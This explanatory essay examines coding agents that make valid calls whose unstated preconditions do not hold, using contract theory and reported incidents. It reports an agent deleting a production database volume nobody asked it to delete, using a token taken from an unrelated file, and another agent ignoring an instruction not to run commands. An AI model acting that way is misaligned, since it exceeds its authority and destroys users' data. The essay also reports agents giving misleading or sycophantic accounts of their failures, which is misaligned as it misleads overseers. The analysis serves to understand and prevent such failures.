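# Coding agents that call familiar functions where their preconditions do not hold

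## What a function requires beyond its name and signature

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. It does much of its work by calling functions and commands that other people wrote, for example to move a file, delete a record or close a connection. Such a call can be valid in the programming language and still do damage, because the function depends on a condition that does not hold when the call runs. Agents have moved files into a folder that did not exist, and one deleted a cloud volume, assuming it belonged to the test environment. In both cases, the agents used real commands with arguments of the right form.

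A semantic precondition of a call is anything that must be true of the program or the world for the call to do what the caller intends, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Human programmers break semantic preconditions too, and most of the vocabulary for the problem is decades older than language models. Agents differ from human programmers in how they learn about functions.

### What an agent sees of a function

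*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. A program around the model sends it a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until a reply contains no tool request. Apart from what the model learned in training, its only information about a codebase is therefore the text in the prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window.

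So the agent has to choose what to read. *TrajMark* (2026) describes the usual steps as searching for names and symbols, then opening a whole file or a bounded region of it. A search for a function typically returns its signature (its name and the types of its arguments and result) and perhaps some call sites (places in the code that call it). The agent sees the function's body only if it opens that code. Some tools are designed to limit how much code the agent reads. An early one, Aider (2023), sent the model a map of the most important classes and functions with their types and call signatures. The reading tool in *CODESTRUCT* (2026) returns small files whole but only a structural summary of large ones, and gives a function's full code when the agent selects it.

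Coding agents often read source code but seem to seldom ask for a function's callers, even when a tool would list them directly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) counted how two agents used a tool that could both show source code and list a function's callers. Reading source made up between 54% and 99% of their queries, depending on the agent, the model and the task set. Queries about relationships (what calls a function, what it calls, and what a change would affect) made up 0.56–1.60% for one agent and 3.24–7.15% for the other. The agents may still have looked at call sites, since an agent can also find callers with a plain text search.

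A function's signature can leave its behavior on unusual inputs unspecified. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of course slides, reports a small trial in which six agents each wrote the same function from a prose description and a typed signature. The function was a rate limiter in which each client has a balance of tokens that refills up to a fixed capacity, and each request uses some. Neither the prose nor the types specified how to handle unusual requests. Given a cost of −1, five of the six versions admitted the request, and four of those raised the client's balance above capacity. Given a cost of 10 against a capacity of 5, five of the six returned a finite waiting time, although the request can never succeed. A scheduler that relied on that time would queue a retry that was certain to fail. Six versions of one function are limited evidence, and these agents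 were writing the function, not calling it. But a caller who sees only `allow(key, now, cost) -> Decision` lacks the same information.

### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the standard notation in 1969. He wrote it slightly differently, but the usual form today is

{P} f {Q}

where f is a piece of program, P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. It means: if P is true before f starts, and f finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For a bank account:

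{0 < n ≤ balance} withdraw(n) {balance = old balance − n}

The triple is a conditional, so it guarantees nothing when P is false. If the account holds too little money, `withdraw` might raise an error, leave a negative balance or empty another account, and the triple would still be true.

Hoare's rule of consequence lets us use the triple to check a single call. If the surrounding code guarantees A at the call site, and A implies P, then {A} f {Q} also holds and the caller can rely on Q. A type checker tests only the small part of this implication that types can express, which here is that n is a number. Whether the balance covers n depends on what happened earlier.

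Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, borrowed a term from commerce and named the pair of conditions a contract. A contract is the stated agreement between a function and its callers about what must hold before the call and what will hold after it. His example is a Paris courier who delivers a parcel within four hours if it weighs no more than 5 kg and the client pays 100 francs. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier owes the client nothing. Likewise, a function whose precondition fails "is not bound to do anything", and the caller is at fault.

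Meyer concluded from this that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the function, never in both, because duplicate checks only add complexity. In Eiffel, the language he designed, the precondition goes in a `require` clause at the top of the function. Python and JavaScript have no such clause, so a programmer who follows Meyer's advice there and leaves out the check may record the condition only in a comment, or not at all. An agent that reads the function body then finds no trace of the condition in the code.

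### A kept contract can still do harm

`withdraw` with too small a balance breaks a precondition of the function itself, and the result is an error or undefined behaviour. A condition of appropriate use is a different thing. When a call breaks one, the function does exactly what it documents, to the wrong thing. Consider

{the file exists} delete(file) {the file does not exist}

and a call on the only copy of somebody's thesis. The precondition held, the postcondition holds, and the contract is intact.

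The caller in such a case has a goal G that goes beyond Q, here deleting the old draft and keeping the thesis. Reaching G requires a further condition U, so that {P and U} delete(file) {Q and G}. Semantic preconditions include both P and U. Whoever writes `delete` can state P but cannot know about anyone's thesis. The theory of contracts does not require them to, since Eiffel Software's tutorial limits assertions to the relationship between two software modules and excludes the one between a module and a human. When P is broken, the agent often gets an error message on its next turn, but a broken U alone produces none because the function still works as specified.

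### Five kinds of semantic precondition

| Kind | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument values | The value lies in the range that the function handles | `withdraw(n)` needs a positive n no larger than the balance |
| Order of calls | Another call has already run | A Java `Cipher` object needs `init()` before it encrypts |
| Stage of life | The object, process or component has reached the right stage | `pool.destroy()` needs every worker to have finished |
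| Identity of the target | The thing named is the thing meant | `send_invoice(id)` needs the id of the customer who bought the goods |
| Surrounding environment | The thread, machine, directory or configuration is the right one | Java's Swing windows need updates to come from one particular thread |

An operation that is valid only at a certain stage of life is a lifecycle-bound operation.

The `Cipher` and Swing examples come from *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017). An API is the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs, and API misuse is a call to an existing API that breaks one of its usage rules. Amann and colleagues sorted 100 misuses in Java, most of them from real projects, by what was missing or superfluous, such as a call, a check on a value or state, a lock, or the right thread. None of their categories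 covers an otherwise correct call on the wrong target, because they were collecting rules that a library imposes on all its callers, and no library can have a rule about which customer a caller had in mind.

*Dealing with Variability in API Misuse Specification* (2021) argues that the correct use of an API can vary by version, company or project, and reports finding no earlier research that took this into account. Dependence on the environment is an older theme. Hoare observed that a program may rely on how a particular machine handles numbers too large for it, and he wanted that reliance listed among the program's preconditions.

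Order of calls and stage of life often describe one fact from two sides, and typestate covers both. A typestate is a description of which operations an object allows in each of its states. Strom and Yemini (1986), in *Typestate*, introduced the idea as a refinement of type: the type fixes all the operations that an object permits, and the typestate fixes the subset that it permits in a particular context. The stock example is a file, which a program must open before reading. *Accumulation Analysis* (2022) gives the rules for a file that a program can reopen:

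| State of the file | `open()` | `read()` | `close()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | becomes open | error | error |
| open | error | stays open | becomes closed |

The variable has the type `File` in both rows, so an ordinary type checker accepts `read()` in both. Strom and Yemini call a bad sequence of operations "syntactically legal but semantically undefined". To add a correct `read()`, an agent has to know which row applies at that line. That depends on what ran earlier, possibly in another function or through a second variable that refers to the same file.

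### An example: `delete_customer`

Suppose that an online shop has this function:

```python
def delete_customer(id: CustomerId) -> None:
    """Delete the customer record."""
    db.customers.delete(id)
```

One program calls it, a job that runs every night:

```python
# retention.py
for customer in last_purchase_over_seven_years_ago():
    close_invoices(customer.id)
    delete_customer(customer.id)
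```

The shop has to keep customer records for seven years. Closing an invoice copies the customer's name and address onto it, so it no longer depends on the customer record. An open invoice still does, because the billing program looks up the customer on every run. Invoices are in a separate database, so the customer database can't block a deletion that would leave an open invoice without its customer record. The people who built the system have an unwritten rule that only the retention job calls `delete_customer`, and only after the customer's invoices are closed.

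Now somebody asks an agent for a button with which support staff can delete a customer. The agent searches for "delete", finds a function with the perfect name, and writes:

```python
def on_delete_clicked(customer: Customer) -> None:
    delete_customer(customer.id)

def test_delete_button():
    customer = create_customer("Test")
    on_delete_clicked(customer)
    assert not customer_exists(customer.id)
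```

The type checker accepts the call because `customer.id` is a `CustomerId`. The function also requires all of the customer's invoices to be closed. The test uses a customer created a few milliseconds earlier, who has no invoices, so this condition is trivially true and the test passes despite the missing step. Hoare complained in 1969 that programmers try a program on a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that it will always work.

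In production, a staff member deletes a customer who has an unpaid invoice, and the page reports success. That night the billing program reaches the invoice, cannot find the customer and stops, so everyone further down the list goes unbilled. The error message points to the billing program, which nobody has changed. Reverting the agent's edit removes the button but does not restore the deleted record. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* likewise says that its coding agent can rewind its edits to files, but not its changes to databases or other remote systems.

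A more careful agent would have read `retention.py`, noticed `close_invoices` on the line above and copied both lines. That satisfies the function's own precondition and keeps the billing program running, but it still violates the condition of appropriate use. The button still destroys the record of someone who bought a lamp last month, even though the shop must keep that record for seven years, and this time no program stops. The agent probably couldn't have worked this out from the code with any confidence. The date filter in `retention.py` might be a rule about deletion or just the purpose of that one job, and one call site isn't enough to tell which.

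### Neighbouring errors

An agent might call `purge_customer(id)`, a function that does not exist. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) classifies this as hallucination. It is the easiest kind of API misuse to catch, because the missing name causes an error at compile time or on the first run.

Choosing the wrong function for the task is harder to separate from calling the right one when its preconditions don't hold. Zhuo and colleagues call the wrong choice intent misuse, and their example is a call to `vs.abs` where the task needs the magnitude of a vector. In the shop, an agent would make this mistake if it were told to remove a customer's saved payment card and called `delete_customer`. One test is whether any state of the world would make the same call right. No state would make deleting the customer the right way to remove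 a card, but the delete button's call would be right for a customer who last bought something eight years ago and whose invoices are closed. The boundary is still soft, because a reviewer could reasonably insist that support staff needed a `deactivate_customer` function all along, in which case the button also calls the wrong function. Zhuo and colleagues judged calls from code snippets and played down categories that depend on the wider project, so only one of their four types, the omission of a required item, comes near the shop's case. It would cover the forgotten `close_invoices` call but not the seven-year condition.

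An agent may also make the call even though the rule is in its prompt. Its code can be identical to that of an agent that lacked the rule, but writing the rule down helps only the agent that lacked it. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what the prompt contained at the moment of the call. The start of the session log is not enough, because Claude Code replaces a conversation that outgrows the context window with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Bolin describes similar compaction in Codex.

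## File commands: moving into a missing folder and deleting through links

A path such as `..\archive` can lead to different places, depending on the command's working directory and any links in the path. Commands that move or delete files act on whatever the path leads to when they run. In two widely reported incidents, an agent used paths that led somewhere unexpected. The evidence for both is weaker than the headlines suggest, and in the first, the user reportedly later found his files.

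### The Gemini CLI incident of July 2025

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out such agents on Windows, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into another folder, `anuraag_xyz project`. He described the result in a blog post. Readers discussed the post on the forum Hacker News, quoting his prompt and the agent's commands, and frontpage carries a copy of that discussion. The quotations give this sequence:

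1. The agent found that it could not rename the folder it was working in and chose another approach.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create a folder beside the current one (`..` stands for the parent directory).
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
4. The subfolders were still in place, because `move *` takes files and skips folders, so the agent tried to move them separately.
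5. It later looked for the moved files and could not find them.

In its closing message, the agent wrote that `mkdir` had probably failed without an error message and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. The project folder was now empty, the agent had no permission to search outside it, and it concluded that the data was lost.

Gupta gave a fuller explanation in his post. He wrote that the new folder was never created, so Windows renamed each file `anuraag_xyz project`, and each one overwrote the file before it. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, repeats the claim that the moves overwrote all but one file. A WinBuzzer news report, which the database reproduces, also says the agent continued after `mkdir` failed. But Gupta had warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis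 with the help of AI.

### What `move` does when the destination does not exist

If the destination is an existing folder, the Windows command `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing by that name exists, `move` treats the last part of the path as a new name for the file. The command is written the same way in both cases.

Suppose that `C:\work\notes` holds `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and an agent wants all three in `C:\work\archive`, which does not exist. In the ordinary Windows command prompt, starting from `C:\work\notes`:

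| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\archive` | `a.txt` becomes a file named `archive` in `C:\work` |
| `move b.txt ..\archive`, run next | Windows asks whether to overwrite the file `archive`; inside a batch script it overwrites without asking |
| `move * ..\archive`, run instead of the first two | Windows refuses to move several files to a single file, and all three stay where they were |
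| `move a.txt ..\archive\`, run instead of the first | Windows reports that it cannot find the path, and `a.txt` stays where it was |

A script that moves the files one at a time therefore causes the loss that Gupta described. Every `move` reports success, but after the third one, `C:\work\archive` is a file with the contents of `c.txt`, and the other two files are gone.

But the agent had used the wildcard form. Two commenters on frontpage said that this form stops with an error when the folder is missing. One of them added that if the files had overwritten each other, one file with the folder's name should have remained on Gupta's desktop, and a third commenter noted that the command output showed no such file. A fourth reported that the wildcard form creates the missing folder. The choice of shell, the program that reads typed commands, may explain part of the disagreement. In PowerShell,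 the newer Windows shell, `move` is a short name for `Move-Item`, a separate command with its own rules.

The `mv` command on Linux has the same ambiguity. Given several files and a missing folder, `mv` stops with an error, but given one file, it renames the file and exits successfully. The `-t` option makes `mv` treat the destination only as a folder. On Windows, the backslash at the end of the path in the table's last row has the same effect. The folder must still exist, but if it is missing, the command now produces an error message, which the agent would read on its next turn.

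### Where Gupta's files turned up

The last comment in the discussion quotes a later message that Gupta reportedly posted on GitHub, in the bug report he had filed with Google. In it, he says that he searched his computer more thoroughly and found the files in the root of the `C:` drive, and he apologises for the alarm. The quotation is second-hand, but it gives the number of the bug report, 4586, and the AI Incident Database links to the same report. The database's entry carries no correction. If the quotation is accurate, this is still the best-known case of an agent reported to have destroyed files by moving them into a missing folder, but the agent lost no files and only moved them to an unexpected place.

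They could have ended up there in several ways. One commenter guessed that `mkdir` had succeeded but the agent's commands reached the project through a link, so `..` led somewhere other than the desktop. Windows works out `..` by removing the last part of the path as written. If the shell had reached the project as, say, `C:\link`, `*` would have matched the project's files while `..` meant `C:\`. The new folder and everything moved into it would have ended up in the root of the drive. This fits what Gupta reportedly found, though nobody has published evidence that his computer had such a link.

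In both versions of the incident, the agent broke a semantic precondition. In Gupta's original version, the folder had to exist before the first move but did not. In the revised version, a folder probably existed, but `..` did not refer to the location the agent intended, so the target was wrong. The shell ran every command as typed. Printing the new folder's full path after `mkdir` would have exposed the problem in both versions.

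The false alarm is also a reason to distrust an agent's account of its own failure. Gemini CLI wrote its closing message from the text in its prompt and could not look at the rest of the disk. Gupta reportedly blamed that message, and later analyses from Gemini and Claude, for misleading him. The incident database still contains his mistaken conclusion.

### The deletion of 48,218 files

If the second incident happened as described, links were central to it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives the fullest account. A developer had written software to analyse historical stock-options data and gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on it. The developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

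The agent completed ten jobs without problems. Its eleventh was to rebuild a test environment, known as the mirror, by making a fresh copy of the old one, applying the repairs and testing the result. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another location on the same computer. These junctions led to the developer's live working files. When the agent cleared out the mirror, the deletion followed the junctions and removed live files too.

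It removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 (87%) were live files. The agent then told the developer that it had broken something.

The deletion also reached the project's Git repository. Git stores the contents of every committed version of a file in an object database, normally in a hidden folder beside the working files. A separate file, the index, lists the names of the files that Git tracks. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of names, but the contents were gone. TechRadar reports that all the stored copies and the history were deleted, while the Argentine news site Infobae describes a partial loss. Many commenters on Gupta's post had recommended committing to Git before letting an agent touch anything. This helps protect against a bad edit, but an agent can also delete a repository on the same disk. Deleting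 through the junctions would not have affected a copy on a remote server.

### How deletion commands treat links

A symbolic link is a file system entry that holds the path of another file or folder. A program that opens the link gets whatever is at that path. A junction does the same, but only for folders on the same computer. Programs can list, read and edit files through either kind of link as if the files were really there, so an agent that only reads files gets no hint that it has passed through one. Listing the parent folder can reveal the link. For example, the Windows command `dir` marks a junction with `<JUNCTION>` and an ordinary folder with `<DIR>`.

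For reading, it makes little difference whether a program acts on the link or on the folder behind it. For deletion it makes all the difference, and common commands do not agree. In this table, `mirror` is a test folder, and `data` is a link inside it that leads to a folder of live files:

| Operation | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| `rm -r mirror` on Linux, where `data` is a symbolic link | The mirror and the link; the live files stay |
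| `rm -r mirror/data/*` on Linux | The live files, because the shell looks up the names behind the link |
| `rmdir mirror\data` on Windows, where `data` is a junction | The junction; the live files stay |
| `del mirror\data` on Windows | The live files directly inside the folder behind the junction, after asking for confirmation |
| Python's `shutil.rmtree("mirror")`, version 3.8 or later | The mirror and the link, of either kind; the live files stay |
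| The same call before version 3.8, where `data` is a junction | The mirror, the junction and the live files |

The last two rows contain the same function call with the same argument. Whether the call is safe depends on the installed version of Python, which isn't visible at the call site.

Agents also write their own deletion code, and here junctions set a trap even for a careful author. Neither TechRadar nor Infobae names the command that Claude Code ran, so the following function is an illustration and not a reconstruction:

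```python
def empty(folder):
    for name in os.listdir(folder):
        path = os.path.join(folder, name)
        if os.path.isdir(path) and not os.path.islink(path):
            empty(path)
            os.rmdir(path)
        else:
            os.remove(path)
```

The function goes through everything in a folder. It empties and removes each real subfolder, but if an entry is a file or a link, it removes only that entry. The link check works for symbolic links because `islink` returns true for them, and the function then removes the link without following it.

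For a junction, `isdir` returns true because the junction points to a folder, but `islink` returns false because it detects only symbolic links. `empty` therefore treats the junction as a real subfolder, calls itself on it, deletes the live files and then removes the junction. Python 3.12 added `os.path.isjunction` to detect junctions. A developer who tried `empty` on Linux would never see the fault, because Linux has no junctions.

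In the notation of the previous section:

{no junction inside `folder` leads out of it} `empty(folder)` {the contents of `folder` are gone, and nothing else is}

The argument is a valid path to a real folder that the agent is allowed to empty. The precondition is about the folder's contents, possibly many levels down, and the function's name and signature don't indicate it.

### What the instruction could and could not do

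Claude Code's prompt explicitly told it to leave the originals alone. On TechRadar's account, the agent broke this rule unknowingly, because it was trying to clear out the mirror and did not recognise the junctions as pointers to somewhere else. To follow the rule, it needed to know that some folders in the mirror were the originals under another path. A more strongly worded instruction would not have supplied that fact, but a statement that the mirror contained junctions to the live files would have, as would a listing of the mirror that marked them.

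The junctions were a problem even before the agent deleted anything. The developer wanted repairs tested on copies, but in those 614 places the mirror linked to the live files instead of copying them, so a repair there would have changed the live files.

The story rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The headline of TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, published on 25 September 2026, includes the word "allegedly". Infobae's figures match TechRadar's, but they come from the same post, so they aren't independent confirmation. Neither outlet cites a session log or a statement from Anthropic. The developer may also have taken the diagnosis from the agent, and Gupta's experience shows that relying on an agent's diagnosis can turn out badly.

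The story has some credibility because its numbers are consistent with each other and older versions of Python's own `rmtree` would have deleted live files in just this way. The case is a reasonable example of how such a deletion can happen, but it provides very little evidence about how often agents delete through links or whether Claude Code is more prone to it than other agents.

### Deletions caused by quoting errors and "~"

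Some deletions look similar from the outside but have another cause. Suppose that Ana keeps her photographs in `/home/ana/photos` and an outdated copy in `/home/ana/photos backup`. She asks an agent to delete the copy, and it runs:

`rm -r /home/ana/photos backup`

The shell splits a command at its spaces, so `rm` receives two paths. It deletes the original photographs, then tries to delete something named `backup` in the current directory. With quotation marks around the path, the command would have deleted the copy.

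The character `~` causes a similar accident. In a Linux shell, an unquoted `~` at the start of a path stands for the user's home directory. Python's file functions do not follow that convention, so a program that calls `os.makedirs("~/cache")` creates a folder literally named `~` inside the current one. An agent that tries to remove this folder with `rm -r ~` instead of `rm -r ./~` deletes the user's home directory.

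These are not precondition errors under the test suggested in the previous section, which is whether any state of the world would make the same call right. The unquoted command would not delete a folder named `photos backup` however Ana's files were arranged. By contrast, Claude Code's deletion would have been right if the mirror had held real copies, and Gemini CLI's `move` would have been right if the folder had existed where the agent thought it did.

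Quoting errors differ in practice from deletions through links. An agent can avoid quoting errors by passing `rm` its arguments as a list, which bypasses the shell's splitting and expansion. This doesn't prevent deletion through a junction, because the command already receives exactly the path the agent meant. One could consistently treat the shell as a function and correct quoting as its precondition, but that would hide this difference and count every typing mistake as a broken precondition.

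An empty variable can cause a precondition error that resembles a quoting error. A clean-up script might contain the line `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, which deletes everything in the build folder. If `BUILD_DIR` is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the command attempts to delete everything on the machine. As with a quoting error, `rm` receives a path that nobody intended, but here the line is correct whenever the variable holds the right folder. The fix is to check the variable first.

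Other users gave smaller examples in the discussion on frontpage. One had seen Claude attempt a hard reset of a Git repository, which discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files, without checking whether it had made all those changes itself. This is also a precondition error, because the reset would have been harmless if Claude had made them all.

Another user reported a call that worked by luck. Claude deleted a whole source file while trying to remove one unused function, then ran `jj undo` to get the file back (`jj` is a version-control program similar to Git). The user thought this was the wrong command, but it restored the file because his instructions happened to make the agent commit after every terminal command, and the agent had just made a commit.

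## Deleting a cloud volume believed to belong to the test environment

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which customers were using, with a single call to its hosting provider, Railway. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. By its later account, it assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

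The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X the next day, gave this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging.
2. It met a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not agree, and decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. A volume is a virtual disk that keeps a service's data when the service restarts.
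3. It looked for an access token, a string that gives a program permission to use an API, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one request, `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data. The volume's backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, so when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

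Crane doesn't explain why deleting a volume would have fixed a credential mismatch. The database may have kept an old password on its disk. The standard Postgres container, for example, sets its password only when it starts with an empty disk, so developers sometimes fix a mismatch in a test environment by deleting the disk and starting again. If that was the problem, the agent's repair would have been reasonable for a disposable database.

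### Why the call did not mention staging

A Railway volume can exist in several environments. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, includes code that looks up an instance by the volume's ID and the environment's ID. The agent's request contained only the volume's ID.

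The agent could therefore have deleted production data in two ways. The volume may have had instances in both staging and production, and the call deleted both. Or the volume may have belonged to production alone, and the agent picked the wrong ID. The agent later wrote that it had not checked whether environments shared the ID, which is weak evidence that the volume was shared, but neither Crane nor Railway confirms this.

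Working in staging did not limit what the call could delete, because a volume ID, unlike a relative path, refers to the same volume wherever the request comes from.

A Railway customer made a similar mistake eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, describes a database that would not start because it had two volumes attached at the same path. The customer used `volumeDelete` to delete one of them, which turned out to hold the production data. The deleted volume's name, `postgres-volume-vnwG`, didn't indicate what was on it. The post doesn't mention an agent.

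### The conditions the call needed

In the notation used earlier, the contract of the call was roughly

{the volume exists and the token permits its deletion} `volumeDelete(id)` {the volume is gone}

Railway kept this contract. The conditions that failed were conditions of appropriate use:

| What had to be true | Was it true? | How the agent could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The volume served staging only | No, it held production data | Look up the volume and its instances through the same API |
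| The backups were stored elsewhere | Not the volume's own backups, though Railway also kept off-site copies | Read Railway's page on backups |
| PocketOS could undo the deletion | Not when the request came through the API | Read Railway's API documentation |
| Someone had asked for the deletion | No | Compare the call with the user's request |

Checking which environment the volume belonged to would have been easy. Railway documented one query that lists a project's volumes and another that returns the details of a volume in a given environment. Both are read-only, and the token the agent had found should have worked for them because it gave access to the whole account.

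Only the condition about staging determined whether the call would delete the right thing. If that condition had held, losing the backups would hardly have mattered, because a disposable test database doesn't need them. The conditions about backups and undoing determined how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Railway's *Backups* includes a warning, though not a prominent one, in a list of caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Wiping normally means emptying a volume and keeping it, but Crane took the sentence to cover deletion as well. The same page describes the backups as copy-on-write, meaning each stores only the data that differs from the volume and the other backups. Another customer, tlonny, had already raised the danger on the forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. This customer often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping production by mistake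 and losing the backups too.

A volume deleted in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects, stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API was immediate. According to Abdelwahab's article, the dashboard also checked that the user was an administrator, required a second login step if the user had set one up, and emailed the administrators. The API documentation called deletion permanent, and a Railway employee told antjanlaban that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. But an agent that had read about the 48-hour period in Railway's general description of volumes could easily have assumed that it applied to the API too.

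### What Railway recovered and what it changed

Reports disagree about whether PocketOS lost its data permanently, mainly because they date from different days. When Crane published his post on 25 April, Railway had not been able to tell him whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his message of 27 April, in which he wrote that Railway's chief executive had just told him the data was back. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that by 30 April both Crane and Railway were saying that Railway had restored it. In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab claims that the customer has all of its data again. Crane's message confirms that data was recovered, but not that all of it was.

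Crane wrote that the call had deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab wrote that it only made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Abdelwahab also described separate off-site copies, which Railway keeps for every customer in case of a disaster, and did not say which copy Railway had used to restore the data. If it was an off-site copy, Crane may have been right that the ordinary backups were gone. Either way, PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help. The employee who answered antjanlaban had not offered to restore the data, and that thread closed automatically with no recovery reported.

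Railway then changed the API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours and can be undone. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each kind of token gives. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a production volume, and the reply on the forum suggests that the grace period covers deleting a volume but not wiping it. Railway's guide to Postgres backups recommends also keeping logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents that the customer can store anywhere.

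The grace period changed what `volumeDelete` does without changing its name or signature. A script that relies on the data being gone when the call returns is now wrong, which could matter if a company has promised to erase somebody's records immediately.

### Misjudgement and disobedience

There are two common readings of the event. On one, the agent misjudged what the call would delete. On the other, which Crane emphasises, it broke rules that were in its prompt. The readings are compatible because they concern different facts, as a comparison of four situations shows:

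| | The volume serves staging only | The volume holds production data |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to delete the staging volume | A correct call | A misjudgement |
| Nobody asked for a deletion | An unauthorised call that may do little harm | An unauthorised call and a misjudgement, as at PocketOS |

There is good evidence that the agent exceeded its task, even without its own explanation. Crane says nobody asked for a deletion, and the agent took a token from an unrelated file to carry it out. A mistake about the volume's scope doesn't explain why the agent searched for a token.

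The evidence that the agent broke a specific rule is weaker. The rule it quoted afterwards forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as forced pushes and hard resets, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command, so the wording did not cover the call. The agent applied the rule by analogy, arguing that deleting a volume was far worse than a forced push. A sensible employee would probably draw the same analogy.

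The agent also quoted a rule against guessing. Crane writes that the rules it referred to are consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and with PocketOS's rules for the project, but he doesn't reproduce the project rules. If the prompt did forbid guessing, the agent broke that rule when it wrongly assumed that the volume belonged to staging. An agent can follow such a rule only if it recognises that it is guessing, and this agent may not have.

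Requiring approval for every deletion would have given Crane's team a chance to stop this one, but a person who sees only `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")` may share the agent's assumption and approve it. antjanlaban had the right to delete a volume but deleted the wrong one. Looking up the volume first would have revealed the production data, but it would not have stopped an agent from deleting staging data that somebody wanted to keep.

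### What the agent's explanation is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, had verified nothing, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as testimony.

The agent's answer is weak evidence of the cause. Like Gemini CLI's closing message, it came from the text in the prompt, which by then included the command, the news of the damage and a question from a user with good reason to be angry. The agent could reread what it had done, but it could not reliably inspect the computation that led to the call. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and mentions research showing that AI agents can be sycophantic, producing what seems likely to please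 the user.

Experiments have also found that models give plausible but false reasons for their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed that models were more likely to choose option A on new questions after seeing examples in which A was always correct. The models justified their choices without mentioning this pattern, even though they explained their reasoning before answering. The PocketOS agent explained its call only after making it, so there is even less reason to assume that its explanation describes why it made the call.

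The parts of the agent's explanation differ in how well other evidence supports them:

- Crane confirms that nobody asked for the deletion.
- A session log could show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation. Crane's post doesn't include one.
- Only the agent's word supports the claim that it guessed the deletion would be limited to staging. It may never have considered the scope of the call at all, and "I guessed" may be a description that it produced when Crane asked.
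- The claim that it violated every principle is exaggerated, at least for the rule about Git commands, as one would expect from a sycophantic answer.

The full session log, including anything the model wrote before the call, would be better evidence. An experimenter could also recreate the situation with harmless data and run it many times, changing one fact at a time. If the agent stopped deleting the volume when its name included "production", that would support the misjudgement reading. If it still deleted the volume, a mistaken belief that the volume belonged to staging would be a poor explanation.

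### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and defers the question of how much the model was at fault. He accuses Cursor of advertising protections that did not stop destructive commands. He also cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent ran more commands after a user told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug. He complains that Railway's API required no confirmation, that the token allowed far more than managing domains, and that the backups were on the volume they were meant to protect. He argues that instructions in a prompt are only advisory, so the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

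Railway accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab argued that the API had treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request, such as one from a deployment script. He pointed out that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones restricted to a single project and environment, which contradicts Crane's claim that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by environment. He conceded, however, that the process for creating a token had not made the right choice obvious.

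Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The restrictions Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not which operations it allows. PocketOS probably used its token to manage production domains, so a narrower token for that job would still have needed access to production. The agent could have deleted the volume with that token too, unless Railway stops such tokens from deleting volumes, which Abdelwahab doesn't mention.

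Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as first replying, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But less than two weeks earlier, a Railway employee had told antjanlaban that the API worked this way.

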